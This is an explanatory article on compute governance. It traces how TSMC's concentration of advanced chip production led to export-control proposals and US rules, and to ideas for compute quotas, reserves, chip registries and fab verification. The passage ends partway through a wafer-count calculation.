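# TSMC as a point of control over advanced AI: the argument in compute governance research

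## How AI chips are made, and the first case for controlling them (2018–2022)

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run systems such as ChatGPT. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. Since about 2018, AI governance researchers have argued that the concentration of production in so few factories gives governments a practical way to observe, steer or restrict the development of AI. The field that grew out of this argument is called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Its central idea is the chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them amounts to controlling everything that comes after.

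The early papers mostly put the chokepoint somewhere other than TSMC. To see why, it helps to know how a chip comes into being.

### From design to data centre

Engineers at a chip designer first arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, using specialised software mainly from US firms. Nvidia dominates this step. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, at 72.8% in late 2017. Like most designers of AI hardware, Nvidia has other companies manufacture its chips.

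The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer of the circuit, machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A photolithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. The cycle repeats dozens of times, with inspection tools checking for flaws, and the whole process takes months. Finally, the fab cuts the wafer into dies, which are unpackaged chips.

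A bare die is of little use for AI because it needs a constant supply of data. A packaging plant therefore mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply. TSMC does much of this advanced packaging itself. Server makers fit the packaged chips onto boards, and data centres wire the boards together. The number of chips matters a great deal at this last stage. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in computing power for training came from using more chips, against about 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that output across the whole chain grows only as fast as its slowest stage.

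### Why so few companies can do it

Photolithography limits how small a fab can make its transistors, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The older machines at advanced fabs use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. They steer the light with mirrors in a vacuum because air and glass would absorb it. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, put the price of one machine at more than $100 million and judged EUV necessary for the 5 nm process node and all later nodes. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. For nodes between 45 nm and 7 nm, a fab can use the previous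 type of machine, argon fluoride immersion, which only ASML and Nikon of Japan supply.

Manufacturers have dropped out at each new node. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the companies that, as of 2019, had or planned capacity to make chips at each size or below. They found 94 at 180 nm, 26 at 45 nm, 12 at 16 nm and three at 7 nm: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Only TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips. Khan and Flynn put the cost of a leading fab at more than $10 billion, and Hwang put it at up to $20 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that building one takes tens of billions of dollars and several years.

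Money has not been enough to catch up with the leading chipmakers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, received nearly $6 billion in state support between 2014 and 2018, equal to more than 40% of its revenue. By 2020 it had reached small volumes at 14 nm, which Khan and Flynn put five years behind the leading edge. Khan thought it lacked know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work, and that this mattered more than blueprints, machines to copy or funding. TSMC had to experiment at length before it could use EUV in mass production, so a rival that obtained the machines would still face a delay.

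Estimates of TSMC's resulting dominance vary with the measure used. Hwang put its share of the world foundry market in 2016 at 59%, with GlobalFoundries next at 11%. Khan and Flynn measured capacity at 16 nm and below by the number of transistors produced, and attributed 52.1% to Taiwanese firms, 24.2% to South Korean firms and 19.1% to US firms. Their count included memory chips, which probably account for much of the Korean share. Both the 59% and the 52.1% are well below the "90%" common in later writing.

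### The argument from cost

Hwang's paper is an early argument that hardware matters for governing AI. Hwang complained that most accounts of AI's social effects mentioned computing power only as what had made recent breakthroughs possible. Chips also affect who can build AI systems and where those systems can run. Governments already treated the chip supply chain as a matter of national security, and the United States had long required licences to export high-performance computers to certain countries. Hwang therefore saw hardware as a possible policy tool. But Hwang also noted that methods that spread training over many small devices, or that learn from fewer examples, might one day reduce the need for large concentrations of computing power and make that tool less effective.

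The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, turned this general interest into an argument about export controls. Khan and Mann (2020), in CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, began by elimination. A government that wants to limit the spread of advanced AI could try to control software, data or hardware. General-purpose software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets, they wrote, which leaves the chips. (Their summary asserts this more than it argues it. The usual reason is that anyone can copy a file, while nobody can copy a chip without a fab.)

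Hardware is only worth controlling, though, if the alternatives to the best chips are much worse. Khan and Mann made two separate comparisons here.

The first is between specialised and general-purpose chips. AI models require enormous numbers of identical, independent calculations. A GPU or other AI chip performs many of them at once, while a central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer, works largely in sequence. AI chips also calculate with less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors, and keep data closer to where they use it. Khan and Mann put the gain in speed and efficiency at tens to thousands of times, and equated a thousandfold gain with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold gain in 20 years, while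 26 years implies doubling every 2.6 years, so they must have assumed that CPUs improved more slowly than a strict reading of the law predicts.

The second comparison, between new and old process nodes, matters more for TSMC because a country cut off from the leading foundries can still design specialised chips but must make them with older technology. Khan and Mann estimated what it would cost to make chips totalling 90.7 billion transistors at each node and run them for three years. They based their model on the specifications of Nvidia's P100, a GPU from 2016.

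*Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, an article from the technology site TechSpot, gives the model's estimates of what a foundry would charge in 2020. The number of chips per wafer, in the last column, is the price of a wafer divided by the price of a chip.

| Process node | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
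| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

Smaller transistors let the foundry fit more chips on each wafer, but the wafer costs more. From 16/12 nm to 5 nm, the wafer price rises more than fourfold and the number of chips nearly sixfold, so the price per chip falls by 28%. From 7 nm to 5 nm, the price per chip rises slightly. On production cost alone, a buyer confined to a node two or three generations old therefore loses very little.

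These prices are rough. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) objects that CSET found depreciation to be about a quarter of TSMC's revenue on average and applied that ratio to every node. TSMC writes off equipment over five years, so by 2020 its 90 nm lines carried no depreciation while its 5 nm lines carried a great deal. Its profit margins also differ by node. Jones concluded that the model set prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Jones has an interest in the matter, as the seller of a competing cost model. If the criticism is right, though, it strengthens CSET's case for new nodes, because old chips cost more than the model assumed and new ones cost less.

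Energy use accounts for most of the remaining cost advantage of newer chips. Larger transistors draw more power for the same calculation, and AI chips in data centres run almost continuously. Even the step from 7 nm to 5 nm cuts power use by 30% at equal performance, according to the TechSpot article, and the savings compound over many generations. On the oldest nodes, the electricity can cost more than the chip. In *Compute is not a commodity*, Buteau reviews a 2026 paper on chip economics by Wenqiang Lu and reports an estimate that leading-node chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones when both production and operation are counted. Buteau warns that the number depends on the assumed design, electricity price and rate of use. CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), put the advantage at "at least 10 times" over a three-year life. It multiplied this by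 the 10 to 1,000 times gained from specialised design, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

Khan and Mann concluded from such ratios that work at the frontier of AI without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible". This conclusion depends on budgets, so it holds better for companies than for governments. They estimated that training a leading system cost up to $100 million. Ten times that would be $1 billion, a daunting sum for an AI lab in 2020 but one a large state could afford. The extra cost also depends on how far behind a country's chips are. A country limited to 90 nm chips would face the full increase, while one limited to 7 nm would face only a small part of it.

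The disadvantage of staying with older chips does grow over time. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 for 5.5 times the launch price, or roughly 37 times the performance per dollar by Epoch AI's estimate. That gain comes from both better design and better manufacturing, so the comparison cannot show how much of it a country would miss if it lost access only to new manufacturing nodes.

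Khan and Mann's report contributes the premise that advanced chips are worth controlling and that a handful of allied countries make them. Later writers often credit Khan and Mann with identifying TSMC as the chokepoint for AI, but they did not. They expressly leave aside the details of the supply chain and the choice of the best targets within it, and refer readers to other CSET work. When they discuss fabs, they say that US, Taiwanese and South Korean companies together control the large majority of suitable capacity.

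### Tools first, then chips

In the brief of December 2019, Khan had already named photolithography the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips, and ranked deposition, etching and inspection machines, which US and Japanese firms dominate, as secondary ones. China had its own fabs but imported nearly all the equipment in them. Khan estimated that without the advanced tools, China's domestic production would eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best, and that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade.

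Khan and Flynn propose a plan with two steps. First, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stop selling China the equipment to make chips at 45 nm and below, so that Chinese buyers continue to depend on foundries in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Second, the Taiwanese, South Korean and US governments use this dependence by continuing to allow chip sales for peaceful commercial purposes while blocking sales to particular users, such as the Chinese military, or for particular uses, such as weapons and surveillance.

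TSMC's role comes in the second step, controls on chips, because it is the supplier China must rely on. The first step, controls on chipmaking tools, preserves that reliance. The order matters because a country that is refused chips but can still buy the machines to make them has a strong incentive to build its own industry. Khan and Flynn warned that controls on chips might be inadvisable until the controls on tools had succeeded.

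Khan and Flynn had a precedent for using chipmaking tools as leverage. In 2018 the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that was still equipping a $6 billion fab. US and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff at once, and the company halted operations. Extending this effect to all of China, Khan and Flynn projected that the country's share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its share weighted by transistors from 3% to 0.2%. The projection assumes that Chinese firms could not keep their existing machines running over the long term without foreign help. Jinhua's collapse is weak evidence for this, because the company was still installing its machines.

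Khan listed several drawbacks to the plan. Toolmakers would lose sales (China accounted for 30% of Applied Materials' revenue and 15% of ASML's), some might move operations to countries without controls, and China might retaliate. Khan and Flynn replied to the first concern that toolmakers would sell the same machines to other buyers, because world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are located. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, advised against unilateral export controls and wanted the United States to agree on controls with like-minded chipmaking countries. CSET largely agreed, since the most important machines were Dutch and Japanese.

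The arguments so far are mostly strategic and aim to keep China dependent and deny its armed forces the best hardware. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) ties the same leverage to a broader purpose. It recommends policies to "protect" the allied lead by limiting China's access to key inputs and to "promote" the allies' own industries. It also argues that democracies in control of advanced chip production can ensure that technologies built on those chips develop "safely and ethically". This claim links export policy to AI governance, but it is much the weaker part of the case, because controlling who gets chips does not by itself determine what the permitted buyers do with them.

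### How US law reached a Taiwanese company

All of this assumed that Washington could make foreign companies comply. An ordinary export control covers what leaves the United States, but TSMC ships its chips from Taiwan. In 2019, the Trump administration restricted US exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but TSMC kept supplying it. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, called the approach clumsy because chip production is so fragmented that even US companies' chips often come from factories elsewhere.

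The foreign direct product rule closed the gap by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Broadly, a foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. No advanced fab can easily escape the second test. Three US companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) sold 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to the market shares in Khan's 2019 brief. CSET had studied dependence on chipmaking tools as a Chinese weakness, but Taiwan was equally vulnerable, which gave US regulators leverage over TSMC.

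In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rewrote the rule for Huawei. Foreign fabs using US equipment now needed a licence to supply the company with chips of its own design, and in August BIS extended the requirement to chips that other firms had designed. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, in May and ended shipments in September. This is the clearest early evidence that a US regulation could determine whom TSMC served without any new Taiwanese law, although the rule applied to a single named company and required no judgement about what any chip was for.

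On 7 October 2022, BIS issued controls that required a licence to export to China any chip that met two thresholds. Its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800, and its data transfer rate to and from other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the controls to chips made abroad, so TSMC could no longer freely make such processors for Chinese customers. The package also restricted equipment for Chinese fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, and barred US citizens and residents from helping those fabs without a licence. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* (2023) treats the rules and the subsidies for US chip factories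 that Congress had passed two months earlier as parts of one effort to restructure supply chains centred on East Asia. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own restrictions on chipmaking tools in May and June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

CSET had argued in print for controls on chipmaking tools almost three years before the October rules, and had named the same allies. The dates and the overlap are consistent with some influence on the rules, but they do not establish how much. The idea was not CSET's alone. The action against Fujian Jinhua came before any of these papers, and Khan and Flynn themselves cite reporting that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop an EUV sale to China. The rules also differed from CSET's advice. The United States acted before its allies did, set the threshold for logic fabs at 16 or 14 nm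 where Khan and Flynn had proposed 45 nm, and restricted chips at the same time as tools instead of waiting for the tool controls to take effect.

A designer that orders chips from TSMC does not always disclose who will end up with them. The October rules did not set out in detail how foundries must check, and BIS did so only in its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025.

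## Computing power as a means of governing AI (2023–2024)

The October 2022 rules used chips as leverage against a rival state. Researchers were meanwhile working out a broader use for that leverage, in which governments would track computing power to oversee AI developers at home and verify agreements abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for this approach. Five of its 19 authors were from OpenAI, a company that such oversight would cover. The paper described a dozen mechanisms without prescribing any, and its authors said they disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

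### What sets compute apart

From 2010 to 2023, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only about every two years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips. A government that wants to know who could build the strongest systems can therefore start by finding out who has the most chips.

Governments usually regulate a product's harmful uses and leave its development alone. Sastry and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for the most dangerous AI models. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so regulators could easily miss it, and copies can spread through publication or theft. A model that helped someone design a pathogen could also do harm far from the computer it ran on. Governments would therefore have to monitor development as well, by tracking something that developers need.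 Sastry and colleagues think compute is the best candidate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Computing power is detectable because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can find most such sites, though an owner might hide one underground. Satellite photographs do not show whether the machines inside are training AI or serving web pages.

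Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Neither is true of published data and algorithms. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. However, speed alone has become a less reliable guide for regulators. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in operations per second, grew 2.6-fold.

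The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties. With so few producers, an inspector can count chips as they leave the factory instead of searching for them around the world. A buyer those producers turn away has almost no other supplier. The count would also be nearly complete, because hardly anyone could secretly build a fab close to the state of the art.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the trained model that results:

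| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements. The last column is a useful check on the argument about concentration. Very few organisations produce the best models, but a model is a file, so concentration does little to make it detectable once a copy gets out.

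The paper also compares chips with uranium, another scarce physical input to a powerful technology. Chip production is more concentrated in places, with only one manufacturer at some steps of the supply chain, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. In other ways chips are harder to control. They emit no radiation that border guards could detect. Once a model is published, people can also use it without repeating the expensive training, whereas anyone building a bomb from a published design still needs enriched uranium.

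### What the paper claims about TSMC

Sastry and colleagues discuss TSMC briefly, writing that it makes "the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips" and depends critically on ASML's EUV machines. They also mention other concentrated steps in the chip supply chain, including the design of data-centre GPUs, where they put Nvidia's share at over 90%.

The often-quoted 90% figure for TSMC is in a footnote, which gives it as the company's approximate share of the 2020 foundry market (chips made for outside customers) at nodes of 10 nm and below. Samsung had the remaining 10%. The footnote cites a 2021 Financial Times article and a 2022 column in the trade paper Digitimes.

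The figure therefore leaves out chips that a manufacturer makes for its own products, as Intel does. It includes processors for phones and laptops, so it is not a share of AI chips. It was already four years old when the paper appeared. Epoch AI's study of 2025 supply, which covers nodes of 3 to 5 nm, also puts TSMC at about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication. For leading-edge AI chips alone, Epoch AI says "nearly all". To say that TSMC makes 90% of AI chips is to misread the footnote and probably to understate the share.

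AI chips are also a small part of what advanced fabs produce. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all chips at 7 nm and below, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. This suggests that governments could regulate AI chips closely without regulating those in phones, laptops and cars.

By 2025, AI chips were less distinct from other chips in wafer production but very distinct in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of advanced logic production, but more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. The 12% is not directly comparable with the 1%, because it is a share of wafers, not chips, and AI dies are large. Still, a rule on packaging would affect almost only AI chips, while a cap on advanced wafers would mostly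 affect other products.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute would give governments three capacities.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. As an early attempt to provide it, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A registry of AI chips would also provide visibility.

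Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. Export controls deny it to some users, and public supercomputers give it to others, such as academics who cannot outbid companies. The paper also discusses reserving capacity for poorer countries and building an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

Enforcement means stopping or punishing those who break the rules. A cloud provider could demand audit results before renting out a large cluster, or cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The paper also discusses controls built into the chips themselves, which it describes as highly speculative.

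A foundry knows how many chips it has made and can make fewer of them, but it cannot tell whether a training run three years later follows safety rules.

### A quota and a reserve

Two of the paper's options act on the supply of new chips to slow AI development if safety work or society at large falls behind.

The simpler option is a quota, a legal limit on how much AI compute the industry may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues call it crude and list several drawbacks. It would raise chip prices, especially hurting buyers who already struggle to afford them. It could also cut chipmakers' profits and so turn powerful companies against it. In theory a cap on output can raise producers' profits, but Sastry and colleagues think that firms in such a concentrated market can already set high prices without one. Chipmakers would also invest less in new fabs, and since a fab takes years to build,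 a government that later lifted the quota might wait years for more chips. Finally, a quota limits only total production, so it gives the government no say in who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

A "compute reserve" would deal with some of these problems. A government or group of governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them. Manufacturers would keep their sales and their incentive to build fabs, and the reserve could refuse to supply buyers it had not vetted.

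In the paper's example, the reserve reviews the evidence on AI progress and safety every six months. If it decides that progress is somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it delivers half the chips in each order from the previous six months, buys the other half itself, and holds them for at least another six months. The reserve could also tell companies and governments which measures of safety they should improve before the next review. It could earn back some of its costs by letting people use the chips it holds for graphics or low-risk AI projects.

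Even at 50%, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing. The reserve would not affect existing chips and would affect the development of better algorithms only indirectly, so it could slow progress but not reverse it.

The reserve would need a great deal of money up front, and its purchases would probably push prices up. Unlike oil, chips also lose value in storage. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a chip held back for six months loses about 16% of its value relative to new hardware. The paper's main concern is the power a reserve would give officials. Governments have rarely let officials set the pace of a whole technical field, and the paper leaves open whether it would be wise to do so here.

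Neither option includes a legal way to compel a factory in Taiwan. The paper suggests that the US government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it place orders that suppliers must fill first. That might work for chips sold by a US company such as Nvidia. A production quota would be harder to impose and would probably need Taiwan's agreement, because the foreign direct product rule governs where chips go, not how many TSMC makes.

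### Where to intervene

A government could also act on the companies before or after the foundry in the supply chain. These companies differ in what they know, what they can withhold, and how soon withholding it would affect the customer.

| Company | What it knows | What it can refuse | When the refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker (ASML) | Which fabs have its machines | New machines, parts, repairs | Years for new machines, possibly much sooner for repairs |
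| Foundry (TSMC) | The chip's design, the number made, who ordered it | Manufacture and packaging | About two to four months |
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Its direct buyers and their orders | Sales and support | At the next delivery |
| Cloud provider (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Access | At once |

A cutoff by TSMC would take months to stop a customer's supply because of the production schedule. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the dies about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. If TSMC stopped starting wafers for a customer today, that customer would keep receiving chips for about four months. If it also refused to package finished dies, deliveries would stop in about two months. Chips already in stock could delay a shortage further.

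A toolmaker such as ASML can affect a country's whole chip industry by refusing to sell to it, but this is a poor way to deal with a single AI developer. ASML does not know whose chips a fab will make, and the machines it has already sold keep running as long as someone can maintain them.

A chip designer knows more than TSMC about who buys its chips, but it sees only its own customers. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs, chips it designed itself. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would not cover TPUs, whereas TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. TSMC has less information about who ends up using the chips, because a designer may sell to a reseller, or another firm may stand between designer and foundry, as Broadcom does in supplying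 Google's TPUs.

Cloud providers can act most precisely because they already record each customer's chip-hours for billing and can end access in the middle of a job. Sastry and colleagues warn that providers profit from granting access, so regulators should make the decisions and providers should only carry them out. Cloud providers also have no control over a company or government that owns its chips. The foundry is therefore most useful for limiting total supply or keeping chips from a known customer, while the cloud is most useful for policing how people use existing chips.

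### Power, privacy and a rival supply chain

Whoever controls compute gains power over a growing part of the economy. Companies might capture the regulator, and an oppressive government might use the controls against its critics. Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards against this: judicial review, public comment on new rules, a review of thresholds at least once a year, and controls imposed in advance only for harms too large to compensate afterwards. They do not explain which court would review a reserve run by several governments. The safeguards would help in a country with working courts, but would do much less for people in countries that have no say in the controls.

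The privacy objection is easier to meet, at least at the foundry, whose records concern companies and not individuals. For cloud computing, the authors reply that rules would apply only at industrial scale. They say that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, but their footnote calculates the cost of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their estimate for GPT-4. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, which makes an ordinary user even less likely to reach the threshold. Commercial secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because a regulator that held every large developer's compute records would be an obvious target for spies.

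A third objection, which Khan and Flynn had raised earlier, is that a country refused chips will try harder to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues largely concede this. They cite the counterargument that China was seeking independence long before the October 2022 controls, and they expect a fully separate chain to be extremely hard to build. The counterargument answers the objection only in part, since controls can strengthen an effort they did not start. The gap was still wide in November 2026, when Epoch AI put the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7% of that of the world's largest, though this comparison covers only one Chinese site.

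### Falling compute needs

The strongest objection to the long-term case is that each level of AI ability needs less compute every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and they estimate that this cost has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold.

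That example is far from typical, because at 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. Estimates also vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

More importantly for chip controls, these are the costs of running a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train. Training costs fall too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

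Pilz, Heim and Brown also explain why this need not make control over compute useless. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i*. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). A given amount of money also buys more performance (the "performance effect"), so the biggest spenders keep advancing as others reach their earlier levels. New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first among the few developers with the most compute, and a government can monitor those few.

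The argument has limits, most of which Pilz and colleagues state. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for reading handwritten digits, the leaders reach it and everyone else catches up. Leaders can also publish their models, or thieves can steal them. Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU.

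Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that the leaders keep spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, and estimates Anthropic's computing costs at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The best-informed buyers would be unlikely to raise their budgets this fast if falling costs had made large budgets pointless. This evidence is indirect, though, because it shows what companies expect to gain from compute, not how large a lead they get.

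The lead also appears short, which is less encouraging for regulators. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Some of those measures may understate the gap, because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum. The finding is about running these models, not training them on one GPU. Large developers train them and then publish them, which is the route around compute barriers that Pilz and colleagues had described. Refusing someone new chips from TSMC therefore will not stop them from running a model with last year's best abilities on a gaming PC.

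How much this matters depends on the danger. Control over new chips remains useful for keeping a rival from getting ahead for as long as more compute produces better models. But it mostly just delays the spread of a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, perhaps by no more than a year on Epoch AI's figures. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use that time to build defences, for instance by having the strongest models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a slightly worse one helped to design.

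## Proposals to count and modify chips at the factory (2023–2026)

Governments can use chips to monitor AI developers only if they know how many chips exist and who has them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how rival countries could use a complete list of chips to check each other's promises about AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, and its owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the saved copies came from the recorded runs, not from a forbidden model trained in secret. They would do this by repeating parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust.

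An owner could evade this check by training on chips missing from the list. Shavit therefore wanted an international group of governments to monitor production at advanced fabs and keep a directory of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or below. Sastry and colleagues proposed a similar international registry in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that setting up a registry of chip owners and locations would take less than a year.

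### From wafer to data centre

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into legal duties. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far smarter than humans. Together, the three proposals suggest a chain of custody like the one below. They leave many details open, so some entries are inferences about who could most easily keep each record.

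| Step | What goes on record | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers started and finished, and the design on each | Foundry |
| Die | Number of dies cut from each wafer | Foundry or packaging plant |
| Test | Dies that work, dies that fail, each working chip's identity | Foundry, test firm or designer |
| Packaging | Which dies and memory stacks went into which unit | Packaging plant |
| Sale | Buyer, quantity, destination | Designer, server maker or reseller |
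| Data centre | Owner, location, identity of each chip | Data centre operator |
| Resale or disposal | New owner, or proof of destruction | Seller or inspector |

Shavit would make the last recorded holder responsible for any wafer or die that disappears on the way. Chips become harder to track after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some of Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice and official approval before any AI chips changed hands or moved. It would also count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

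The register also needs a way to tell chips apart, and a printed serial number is not enough. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for real servers that had already gone to China.

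A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is much harder to copy. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature without seeing the key. Advanced AI chips already have such keys. Sastry and colleagues also mention physically unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint, but call the idea preliminary. Both methods work only when the chip is powered on, so they cannot identify a chip in a shipping crate.

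### Counting what a fab makes

A register would miss any chip that a fab never declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers how inspectors might use methods adapted from nuclear treaties to detect undeclared production.

A fab could under-report the output of its known machines. To catch this, inspectors could put sensors on the machines or their power supplies, and compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output. The simplest check is that the number of blank wafers bought, minus those scrapped or still in stock, should equal the number processed. The fab might also hide extra machines, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans and look for secret rooms. A state that built a whole secret fab would have to buy specialised equipment, which inspectors could detect from the suppliers' sales records. Baker presents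 this as evidence that verification is feasible, but does not recommend it.

How accurate would the count have to be? Suppose a foundry wants to make 100,000 undeclared H100s. The H100's die has an area *S* of 814 mm², and the wafer has a diameter *d* of 300 mm. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts an allowance for incomplete dies at the edge:

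π(*d*/2)²/*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

If 80% of the dies work (an assumed yield), each wafer provides about 50 usable chips, and the foundry needs about 2,000 wafers.

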